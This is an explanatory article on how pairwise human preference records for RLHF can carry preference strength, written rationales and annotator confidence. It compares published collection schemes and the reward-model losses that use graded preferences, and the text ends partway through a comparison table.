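# Preference strength, rationale and confidence fields in pairwise comparison of AI responses

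## What a comparison record contains and what the extra fields could add

Pairwise comparison is a standard way of collecting human judgements for training language models. A human annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers store the result as a comparison record, which holds the prompt, both responses and the choice. They use thousands of these records to train a model to produce the kind of response people choose, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many collection schemes, annotators also record how much better the chosen response is, why it is better, and how sure they feel.

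Developers ask for comparisons because, as Nathan Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. But the choice is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the annotator has only picked the less wrong one.

### From choices to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, shows the usual steps. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single score. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to write high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Human judges preferred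 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from example summaries. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparison records, without a separate reward model.

Both methods usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It ties the chance that an annotator prefers response A to the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

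P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference, often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). The difference between the score of the chosen response and that of the rejected one is the reward gap. For each record, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

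If the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or a 73% probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If the rejected response scores higher by 1, the loss rises to 1.313. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

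### One record, bare and filled in

An invented record in its barest form might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge? |
| Response A | Three to four days in a sealed container. Cool it quickly first. |
| Response B | Up to two weeks, as long as it still smells fine. |
| Choice | A |

The choice gives the preference direction and nothing else. A fuller scheme would put three more questions to the same annotator:

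| Extra field | Question to the annotator | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | How much better is the chosen response? | Much better (3 on a scale of 1 to 3) |
| Rationale | Why did you choose it? | "B could make someone ill. Rice can go bad before it smells." |
| Self-reported confidence | How sure are you that the choice is right? | 4 out of 5 |

Preference-strength scales and their wording vary considerably between schemes. If a record stores only the choice of A over B, it has the same effect under the plain loss whether B posed a health risk or A was just slightly better punctuated. The record also doesn't show why the annotator chose A. Another annotator might have chosen A for its tidier wording without noticing the health risk in B, and the stored choice would be identical.

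### Strength and confidence

Either preference strength or confidence can be high while the other is low, though the two are easy to confuse because a person who finds one response much better is often sure of it too. If two responses are identical except that one misspells "necessary", any careful annotator will be certain which is better but will think the difference trivial. Now suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and one response says yes while the other warns of a dangerous interaction. The annotator half remembers reading about the interaction but can't check. The warning is the vastly better response if the memory is right, but a false alarm if it is wrong. An accurate record would show high strength and low confidence, but a single scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" can't record the two separately.

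Ties carry the same ambiguity, since an annotator may mark one because the responses are equally good or because it is impossible to tell which is better. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "Tie" for equal quality and a different label for pairs the annotator cannot judge reliably. That label also covers pairs in which both responses are wrong, so even this scheme does not record doubt in its own field.

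The distinction has a mathematical form. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat an annotator's impression of a response as its real value plus random error, and let the size of the error, q, vary from prompt to prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

A gap of 1 with noise q = 1 and a gap of 4 with q = 4 both give a 73% chance of preference. A developer can therefore estimate only the ratio of gap to noise from choices, however many they collect. A question about strength is meant to measure the gap, and a question about confidence is meant to measure the ratio.

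It is less clear whether annotators answer the strength question that way. Khorasani and colleagues examined HelpSteer3, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which several annotators graded each pair. They withheld one annotator's judgement at a time and kept the cases where all the others agreed on the direction. The withheld annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or lower on a three-point scale, and 100% of the time when it was higher. Stated strength therefore predicts whether another person will make the same choice, at least when the other annotators are unanimous. But the test cannot distinguish a large difference in quality from one that is only large relative to the noise, and it does not justify reading a strength grade as a probability of being right.

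### What a bare choice leaves to inference

If 100 annotators judged the same pair and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a reward gap of almost exactly 1, so the size of the preference could be estimated from the count. The Bradley–Terry model works this way in competitive games, where it originated according to Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They point out that language-model data are much sparser. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison in order to cover more comparisons. Each response is also compared with few others. In the HelpSteer2 training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have only one pair of responses.

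With a single vote, the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so a model free to score each response separately would widen the gap without limit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains why this does not ruin reward models in practice. A neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores, so votes on many related pairs partly substitute for repeated votes on one. In simulations with known true values, ordinary Bradley–Terry models recovered some information about the size of the gaps from choices alone, though less than models also given a signal of preference strength.

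Even repeated comparisons would not show how much better one response is, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The paper compares correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously false medical advice. Annotators would choose the improved response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements the same importance. This follows from the ratio formula because the spelling correction, though worth little, is something hardly anyone misjudges.

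### Why size matters

The order of preference is enough to pick the better of two finished responses, but not to weigh a risky option against a safe one, an example Kaufmann and colleagues use. Suppose the risky option turns out well 95% of the time and disastrously 5% of the time, while the safe option is always mediocre. The mediocre outcome has a value of 0 and the good one a value of 1. If the disaster is worth −10, the risky option averages 0.45 and is the better bet. If the disaster is worth −30, the risky option averages −0.55 and the safe option is better. An annotator comparing the outcomes two at a time would make the same choices in both cases, because good still beats mediocre and mediocre still beats disaster.

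Training involves trade-offs of this kind even when no single response is a gamble, because a change that improves a model on some prompts makes it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Choices alone give the training algorithm no information about on which prompts a worse response would matter least. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

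Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar result while allowing unlimited comparisons without any error. In their simplest example a model cannot tell three queries apart and must apply one strategy to all of them. With illustrative numbers filled in, the values look like this:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
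| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Z is the best strategy overall but does not rank first on any query. Standard RLHF works here like an election that gives two points for first place and one for second. X gets 4 points, Z gets 3 and Y gets 2, so training selects X. In the general version of the result, the possible shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies available to the model.

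Both proofs concern the worst case. They show that no method can succeed for every set of values a developer might hold, but they leave open how much ordinary training loses. Zhao and colleagues accept that RLHF has worked well for instruction following and safety. They expect the damage mainly in reasoning, where habits such as going back to check a step look like wasted effort on easy problems. It is also unclear how much a short strength scale would help, because, as Whitfill and Slocum note, a grade of 5 does not mean five times as much as a grade of 1. They instead asked annotators how much money they would pay for the better response.

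### Three uses for an extra field

A developer can collect a field without using it. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the textbook, that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A developer who keeps the extra fields can use them as training targets, as weights or filters, or to audit annotators and guidelines.

When a field is used as a training target, the model learns to predict or match it. With rationales, a reward model learns to write an assessment before it gives its verdict. Stated confidence can become a soft label, such as 0.8 instead of 1 for the preferred response. Strength is harder to use because the Bradley–Terry model was designed for two-way choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that it offers no systematic way to use graded answers. Researchers have therefore proposed several modified losses.

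Weighting changes how much a record counts, and filtering determines whether it counts at all, without changing the target. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators state on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. For each annotator, they worked out the confidence level above which they expected the annotator's labels to agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that level to choose between reward models. The same filter did not help in training, where low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to include than to leave out. Preference strength can also be used to filter records. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test set limited to pairs in which participants had marked one response "much better", because their slight preferences were too inconsistent when they judged the same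 pairs again three days later.

Auditing requires no change to training. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so that they could find disagreements and show them to the people involved, and their website let annotators explain a decision or object to a question. Explanations help because disagreements have many possible causes, which need different remedies. For example, one annotator may have misread the prompt, or the guidelines may not cover the point at issue. According to Lambert, outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the guidelines its annotators received. Stored rationales would let an auditor check one part of this: whether annotators applied the guidelines when they chose, provided that they wrote down their actual reasons.

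## What collection schemes ask and the reasons they give

A strength grade or a rationale is hard to interpret without knowing the question the annotator answered, and developers seldom publish their questions. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have described seven schemes from 2020 to 2025 in enough detail to compare.

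### OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's summarisation project, the nine-point scale measured confidence, not preference strength. Annotators could also register indifference, and Stiennon and colleagues excluded those answers when measuring agreement. Before comparing two summaries, annotators read them without the original Reddit post and wrote down what they took each to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who has read the post can easily miss.

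The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another and expected annotators to learn the trade-offs from practice and feedback. During training, annotators sometimes found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

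OpenAI's next scheme, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), was much more elaborate. It was designed for WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the web and answers questions with references. The researchers wanted each comparison to be as unambiguous as possible, to reduce noise in the labels. An annotator first checked that the question made sense, then read one answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked each claim for relevance and support. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge, so annotators did not have to research facts themselves. After doing the same for the other answer, the annotator compared the two on several points, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and finally on overall usefulness. Each comparison had the same five options: "A much better",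 "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

For most of the project, annotators had to complete every step in only 10% of tasks and could give just the final rating in the rest. Nakano and colleagues trained on the final rating alone and merged "much better" with "better". They also had the reward model predict some of the annotators' other answers as a side task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The 19,578 comparisons they released include a strength score between −1 and 1, so other researchers can still use preference strength.

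Anthropic gave its annotators far less guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an interface in which crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from that reply. For a separate dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let people apply their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, hoping that varied data and many judges would give as much value for money as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

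The interface also recorded preference strength. According to Lambert, the scale had eight points, four on each side, and crowdworkers could add notes on the conversation. The researchers used the strength grades only to filter the data, dropping every comparison with the weakest grade and weighting the rest equally.

### Meta's four grades

*Llama 2* is Meta's 2023 report on a family of openly available chat models. Annotators for the project wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and had to choose one. They then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's researchers chose two-way comparison over other formats mainly because it let them collect the most varied prompts. They gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

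The researchers collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but are plainly unsafe, and a single question would have left annotators to weigh helpfulness against safety. For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the safety dataset, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. The researchers excluded pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer response.

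Meta built the grades into the reward model's training loss so that the model would learn to put the two scores further apart when the responses differed more.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar scale, except that the lowest grade is "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. Meta also added a step after the choice in which annotators could improve the preferred response, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise. Some records therefore contain three ranked responses (edited, chosen and rejected). The edits can partly serve as a rationale because they show what the annotator thought the better response still lacked, but they don't directly show why the other one lost.

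Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. It also removed preference strength from the reward model's loss because including it helped less as the dataset grew. Meta asked annotators nearly the same question about strength as it had for the previous generation of models, but now used the answers to filter pairs rather than to shape the reward model's scores.

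### The HelpSteer2-Preference protocol

NVIDIA's guidelines are much more explicit about what each grade means. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compare the two responses by choosing one of seven options. In six of them, Response 1 or Response 2 is "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the researchers code from −3 to 3 with no zero. The seventh is "Neither response is valid". Finally, annotators justify their choice in writing.

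The guidelines set an order of priority for the comparison: following instructions comes first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators should search the internet when they are unsure whether something is correct. The rules for each option are as follows:

| Option | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of personal preference, such as a small difference in clarity or formatting. There is no difference in instruction following or correctness. If the responses are tied in every other way, prefer the shorter one. |
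| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate. Both may be correct, with one clearer or better formatted. Both may miss instructions to the same degree, with only the worse one having further flaws. Or the better one may be misleading or follow only some instructions, while the worse one is wrong or follows none. |
| Much better | One response is correct and the other is not, or one follows all the instructions and the other does not, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting. |
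| Neither response is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. This is only for egregious failures. |

The guidelines illustrate each option. In one example, the user asks for a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions, lettered in lower case from D. One response uses "d", "e", "f" and "g". The other uses capitals and wrongly suggests that respiration and exercise release oxygen, so the first is "much better". In another example, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Neither response is valid, and it would be pointless to ask which is less wrong.

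These rules help annotators use the grades in the same way, but they also limit what a grade can mean. The top grade applies whenever one response is correct and the other is not, whether the error is in a film's release date or the dose of a medicine. The grade mostly describes the kind of fault that separates two responses to one prompt and does not measure how much harm the fault would do. A developer would need to know that harm to weigh one prompt against another.

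Scale AI, a data-labelling company, gave each pair to three to five annotators, who worked independently. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. They discarded a pair if those three answers were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of pairs. In their example, the answers are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would discard the pair.

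The researchers also left out of training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. Because the scale has no zero, annotators who disagree about the direction can be within two points of each other only if they answered −1 and 1. In all these pairs, therefore, annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions. After both filters, 7,118 pairs remained, and the retained annotators agreed on the direction of every one.

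Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give several reasons for this design. They wanted to compare reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on choices, using the same prompts and responses, and earlier attempts to derive choices from ratings had worked poorly. Two responses can also both deserve 3 out of 5 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, which the researchers take as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. They may well be right, but annotators were told to choose the shorter response in a tie, which could account for some of the consistency.

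The researchers asked annotators for justifications to make the data easier to interpret and to test whether a reward model could learn from them. The guidelines gave little advice on how to write one, beyond telling annotators to refer to the responses as "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". The researchers removed the 7.6% of justifications that did not plainly state which response was better. To their knowledge, theirs was the first open dataset of general-purpose comparisons with reasons written by people.

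### What HelpSteer3-Preference changed

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven options and contains 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as the previous dataset. General prompts make up 46% of the pairs, and the rest concern science and engineering, computer code or languages other than English. The pairs were judged by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged the specialised prompts needed a relevant degree, experience as a software engineer or fluency in the language concerned. All annotators could use a search engine but not a language model.

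The new guidelines tie strength to the helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" requires a difference of 0 or 1 point, "better" 1 or 2, and "much better" at least 2. An annotator who has rated the responses 4 and 2 must therefore choose between "better" and "much better". This should make the grades more consistent with the ratings. But the strength field then adds less to a dataset that already contains the ratings, since it adds information only when the ranges overlap or the ratings are equal.

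The guidelines also cover how to weigh faults. Suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response despite its two mistakes, because the user asked who won.

Annotators now had to explain their preference in 10 to 50 words, usually one or two sentences, and the average length of a justification fell from 483 characters to 215. To keep the output uniform, the researchers required the first sentence to follow a formula, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which repeats the grade and takes up eight of the words. They also ruled out lists, vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". Annotators wrote another 50 to 250 words on each response's helpfulness score, but they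 could not refer to the other response there, so only the short justification compares the two.

Annotators had to skip some prompts, including requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is sensible for an open dataset, but it removes many of the prompts on which a bad answer would do the most damage. A reward model trained on these grades would have few examples of very harmful mistakes.

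Even with the same seven options, groups of annotators used the scale differently. For the general, scientific and coding prompts, handled by Scale AI, the most common results were near "better" in one direction or the other. For the multilingual prompts, handled by another company, Translated, results clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Grades can be pooled if the prompts explain the difference, but not if the vendors' habits do, because the same grade would then mean different things in different parts of the dataset.

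### The schemes by field

| Scheme | Graded scale | Tie option | Written reason | Confidence question | Use of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Nine points, for confidence | Indifference allowed | Optional | The scale itself | Choosing between reward models |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Two grades each way | Yes | None described | No | Merged for training, but released |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Four grades each way | No | Optional notes | No | Weakest grade dropped |
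| Llama 2, 2023 | Four grades each way | No | None described | Part of the lowest grade | Built into the loss |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Four grades each way | No | None described, but optional edits | No | Lowest two grades dropped |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Three grades each way | Only "neither valid" | Required | No | Released and tested in modified losses |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Three grades each way | Only "neither valid" | Required, 10–50 words | No | Released and used as a target for generative reward models |

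None of the seven schemes collects both strength and confidence ratings. OpenAI's summarisation project asked about confidence instead of strength, and one of Llama 2's grade labels mentions uncertainty. The other five give annotators no explicit way to record doubt. Written reasons are also uncommon, and only NVIDIA required them. Strength is the only extra field that nearly every developer asked for, though several used it only to discard records.

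### Forced choice or a tie option

Five of the seven schemes do not let annotators call two good responses equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, following Anthropic and Meta, say they wanted to discourage fence-sitting and make annotators look harder for differences, even minor ones. The worry is reasonable, because annotators could choose a tie just to finish a tedious comparison quickly. Nakano and colleagues had a similar problem with flags that let annotators mark a question as unsuitable and skip it. They eventually removed the flags because they felt people were using them too often.

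Still, the hoped-for benefit has not been demonstrated. Testing it would require giving the same pairs to similar annotators with and without a tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite survey research from 2000 in which forced-choice rankings gave more differentiated answers than ratings did, but that result does not show what happens when a ranking question also permits a tie.

The harm done by forcing a choice depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose two responses are equally good. If the annotator can record a tie, the developer can treat it as a 50% chance of either response winning, as Nakano and colleagues did. The Bradley–Terry loss is then 0.693 for a reward gap of 0 and 1.127 for a gap of 2, so training pulls the two scores together. If the annotator has to pick one and picks A, the loss is still 0.693 for a gap of 0 but only 0.127 for a gap of 2 in favour of A,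 so training pushes apart two scores that should be equal.

With many annotators this problem largely goes away. If half pick A and half pick B, the average loss is the same as for a tie. Forced choice is therefore easier to defend in NVIDIA's schemes, which use three to five annotators per pair, than in a scheme that collects one judgement per pair.

However, it works only if people who see no difference split evenly, and NVIDIA's tie-break rule, which is to choose the shorter response, is likely to prevent that. If three annotators find two responses equal and follow the guidelines, the dataset will show a unanimous slight preference for the shorter one instead of a tie. Filters for disagreement would not remove it, and a reward model could learn from it that people like short answers. A coin toss would have been a safer tie-break, though harder to explain to annotators.

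People may also favour a response because of its position on the screen. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of that difference came from the "slightly better" grade, where the figures were 18.5% and 14.8%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favour what they read last. A preference for the last response read would probably show up mostly in close pairs, because little else separates the two responses.

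Among the justifications that did not clearly state a preference, the researchers found some that called the two responses equal. These annotators had been required to choose one response, so their grades could not record the tie.

Developers who forbid ties often filter out roughly the records that annotators might have marked as ties. Anthropic dropped the weakest grade, Meta dropped the lowest two for Llama 3, and NVIDIA dropped pairs whose average was near zero. Filtering lets developers move the cut-off after collection, but they also pay for many comparisons that never reach training. Treating those comparisons as ties with 50% labels would have kept them in the training data.

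Some schemes offer other ways to avoid choosing between responses. Lambert notes that Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, has a tie button. NVIDIA has a "neither valid" option for pairs in which both responses are bad, but no equivalent for pairs in which both are good.

### Scales that ask two questions at once

The lowest grade in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", combines a judgement about the responses with a judgement about the annotator's own knowledge. Annotators will choose it if they have checked both responses carefully and found almost no difference, but also if they could not follow either one. Meta's reward models predicted the annotator's choice only about 55% of the time in this grade, barely better than guessing, but the figure cannot show which kind of case was responsible. A more expert annotator might have helped if the original annotators could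 not follow the responses, but not if the responses were nearly equal.

Meta's scale can't properly record the earlier medicines example, where strength is high and confidence is low. An annotator who chose "significantly better" would hide their doubt, while one who chose "negligibly better / unsure" would hide the size of the difference and cause the training algorithm to keep the two scores close. A pair that differs only in the spelling of "necessary" could get the same lowest grade, even though the annotator has no doubt about which response is better.

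The results would be almost the reverse on Stiennon and colleagues' scale. The spelling pair would go near one end because the annotator is certain, and the medicines pair would go closer to the middle. A researcher who merged the two datasets and treated both scales as measures of preference strength would give the spelling mistake more weight than the drug interaction.

Removing the word "unsure", as Meta did for Llama 3, makes the label cleaner but gives unsure annotators no instruction. Presumably many will still choose the lowest grade. This would have done little harm for Llama 3, since Meta discarded that grade, but it matters more when a developer trains on every grade.

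NVIDIA's scale mixes questions in a less obvious way. Its "slightly better" grade covers both minor differences and matters of personal preference. An annotator may strongly prefer a playful answer to a formal one while accepting that many people would disagree. Under the guidelines, they should still choose "slightly better", the lowest grade. A developer who reads that grade as a small difference in quality would be wrong about this annotator, although it might be a fair guess at the average over many people.

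Averaging several annotators' answers also mixes how large they thought the difference was with how much they agreed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the overall grade is 2 if three people all answer 2 ("better"). It is also 2 if two answer 3 ("much better") and one answers 1 (a slight difference), because the average of 2.33 is rounded. In the second case, the person who answered 1 may have missed an error that the others saw.

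A rationale could record doubt that is otherwise missing. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines illustrate the grade "better" with two answers on renewable energy, and the sample justification is that "one could consider" the first response better because it has additional information. This is more tentative than the rule, which reserves the grade for a response that is clearly better. Under the later HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, however, even an unsure annotator must open with a flat statement of the grade and may not write "I think that", which makes it harder for a reader to tell a hesitant judgement from a firm one.

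## How stated strength enters a reward model

A grade such as "much better" has to become a number before a training algorithm can use it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that includes Lambert's chapter on preference data, no method of using preference strength has become standard.

Researchers who use stated strength to train a reward model mostly choose between a margin loss, a scaled loss, soft labels and ordinal regression. These methods rest on different assumptions about what an annotator means by a grade, and they can produce quite different scores from the same records.

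### What each loss assumes

In the formulas below, "gap" is the reward gap, so the plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(gap).

Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss in *Llama 2*. They subtracted a margin, m, from the gap:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

In the larger of the two sets of margins they tried, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. A pair in the top grade therefore needs a gap 3 points wider than a pair in the lowest grade to reach the same loss. A developer with separate ratings of the two responses can use the difference as the margin, so ratings of 5 and 2 also give a margin of 3.

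Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, show what an annotator's grade must mean for this formula to be correct. They start from a standard interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator's impression of each response is its score plus random error. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the chance that the perceived gap exceeds m is σ(gap − m). The margin loss is therefore correct if a grade of m means "I perceived a gap of at least m". But an annotator who says "slightly better" usually also means that the difference was not large, and the margin loss does not use that information.

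Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. They moved the number outside the logarithm:

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including each "much better" record three times in the training data. The formula makes no assumption about how people pick grades, and the method gives no basis for assigning "much better" a weight of three instead of two or ten.

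With soft labels, the developer replaces the definite winner with a target probability, p:

soft-label loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

If many people judged the same pair, p can be the share who chose the response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label this way, as an estimate of the true probability that someone would prefer the response. With one graded judgement, the developer has to convert the grade into a probability. Typical values for a four-grade scale are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from strongest to weakest. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the label from the difference in quality, as p = σ(γ × difference), and tunes the multiplier γ on validation data. Both conversions assume that strength indicates how likely another judgement is to go the same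 way, which is closer to a question about confidence than to the question annotators answer in most schemes.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues propose ordinal regression in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. In their main version, called the ordered logit, an annotator forms a noisy impression of the gap and reports the grade whose band contains it. Thresholds mark the edges of the bands, and training adjusts them along with the scores. If the gap is the score of A minus the score of B, the formulas are:

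P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

ordered-logit loss = −log P(grade)

With illustrative thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, a true gap of 1 in A's favour would produce these grades:

| Grade | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −2.5 | 2.9% |
| B better | −2.5 to −1.5 | 4.7% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
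| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| A better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 19.5% |
| A much better | Above 2.5 | 18.2% |

The idea predates the paper, which claims to be the first principled framework for such data. Its new step was to train a language model's scores and the thresholds together. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) described models for the same kind of seven-grade scale, some of which simplify to Bradley–Terry when there are only two grades. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) covers a version with two grades each way and no tie, which would suit a forced-choice scheme. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses ordered categories, but they are ratings that the model gives to a single response, and the method doesn't use strength grades from annotators.

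Afsharrad and colleagues object that the other three methods have no mathematical model of how people assign grades. This objection is fair for the scaled loss but too strong for the margin loss. In the example above, the top band has no upper threshold, so the probability of "A much better" is σ(gap − 2.5), which gives exactly the margin loss with a margin of 2.5.

The two methods differ on the lower grades. Suppose an annotator called A "slightly better" and the reward model puts the gap at 5. The margin loss with m = 1 is only 0.018, because the gap is well above the minimum. The ordered-logit loss is 4.0, because an annotator who perceived a gap near 5 would have chosen a higher grade. Ordinal regression can therefore correct a reward model that overestimates a small difference, as can soft labels. The margin and scaled losses always push towards a wider gap.

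The ordered logit models a person choosing a grade. HelpSteer2 data do not quite fit this model, because NVIDIA produced each stored grade by averaging several annotators' answers and rounding the result. The thresholds learned from this data therefore reflect the averaging as well as the annotators' judgement.

All four methods also work with DPO, which scores a response by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. Amini and colleagues developed their version of the margin for DPO, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained DPO models with both margin and scaled losses. Afsharrad and colleagues derived an ordinal version but left testing it for later.

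### One record under each loss

Suppose an annotator says A is much better than B, the top grade of three, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. The table shows the loss and its slope, which is how fast the loss falls as the score gap widens.

| Loss | Value used for the top grade | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Margin | Margin of 3 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
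| Scaled | Weight of 3 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Soft label | Target of 0.95 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Ordered logit | Lower threshold of 2.5 | 1.701 | 0.818 |

The soft-label figure is 0.95 × 0.313 + 0.05 × 1.313. The model gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the slope is the gap between that and the 95% target. The plain loss in effect has a target of 100%, so its slope is slightly steeper.

The model has ranked the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still high because the formula subtracts 3 from the gap of 1. The loss and slope are the same as the plain loss gives for a wrongly ranked pair with a gap of −2. The margin loss still pushes the gap wider at a gap of 3, where its slope is 0.5, and it doesn't fall to 0.049 until the gap reaches 6, compared with 3 for the plain loss.

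Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that such a high loss could lead a model away from predictions it already gets right. The margin loss cannot do this on the pair itself, because it only ever pushes the gap wider. Any harm would have to come indirectly, from changes to parameters that also affect other pairs. Their comparison of loss values also overstates the difference between the two methods in this case, because training depends on the slope of the loss, and the slopes are close, at 0.881 and 0.807.

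The difference is much clearer elsewhere:

| Gap on a "much better" pair | Slope of margin loss | Slope of scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct by a wide margin) | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.998 | 2.858 |

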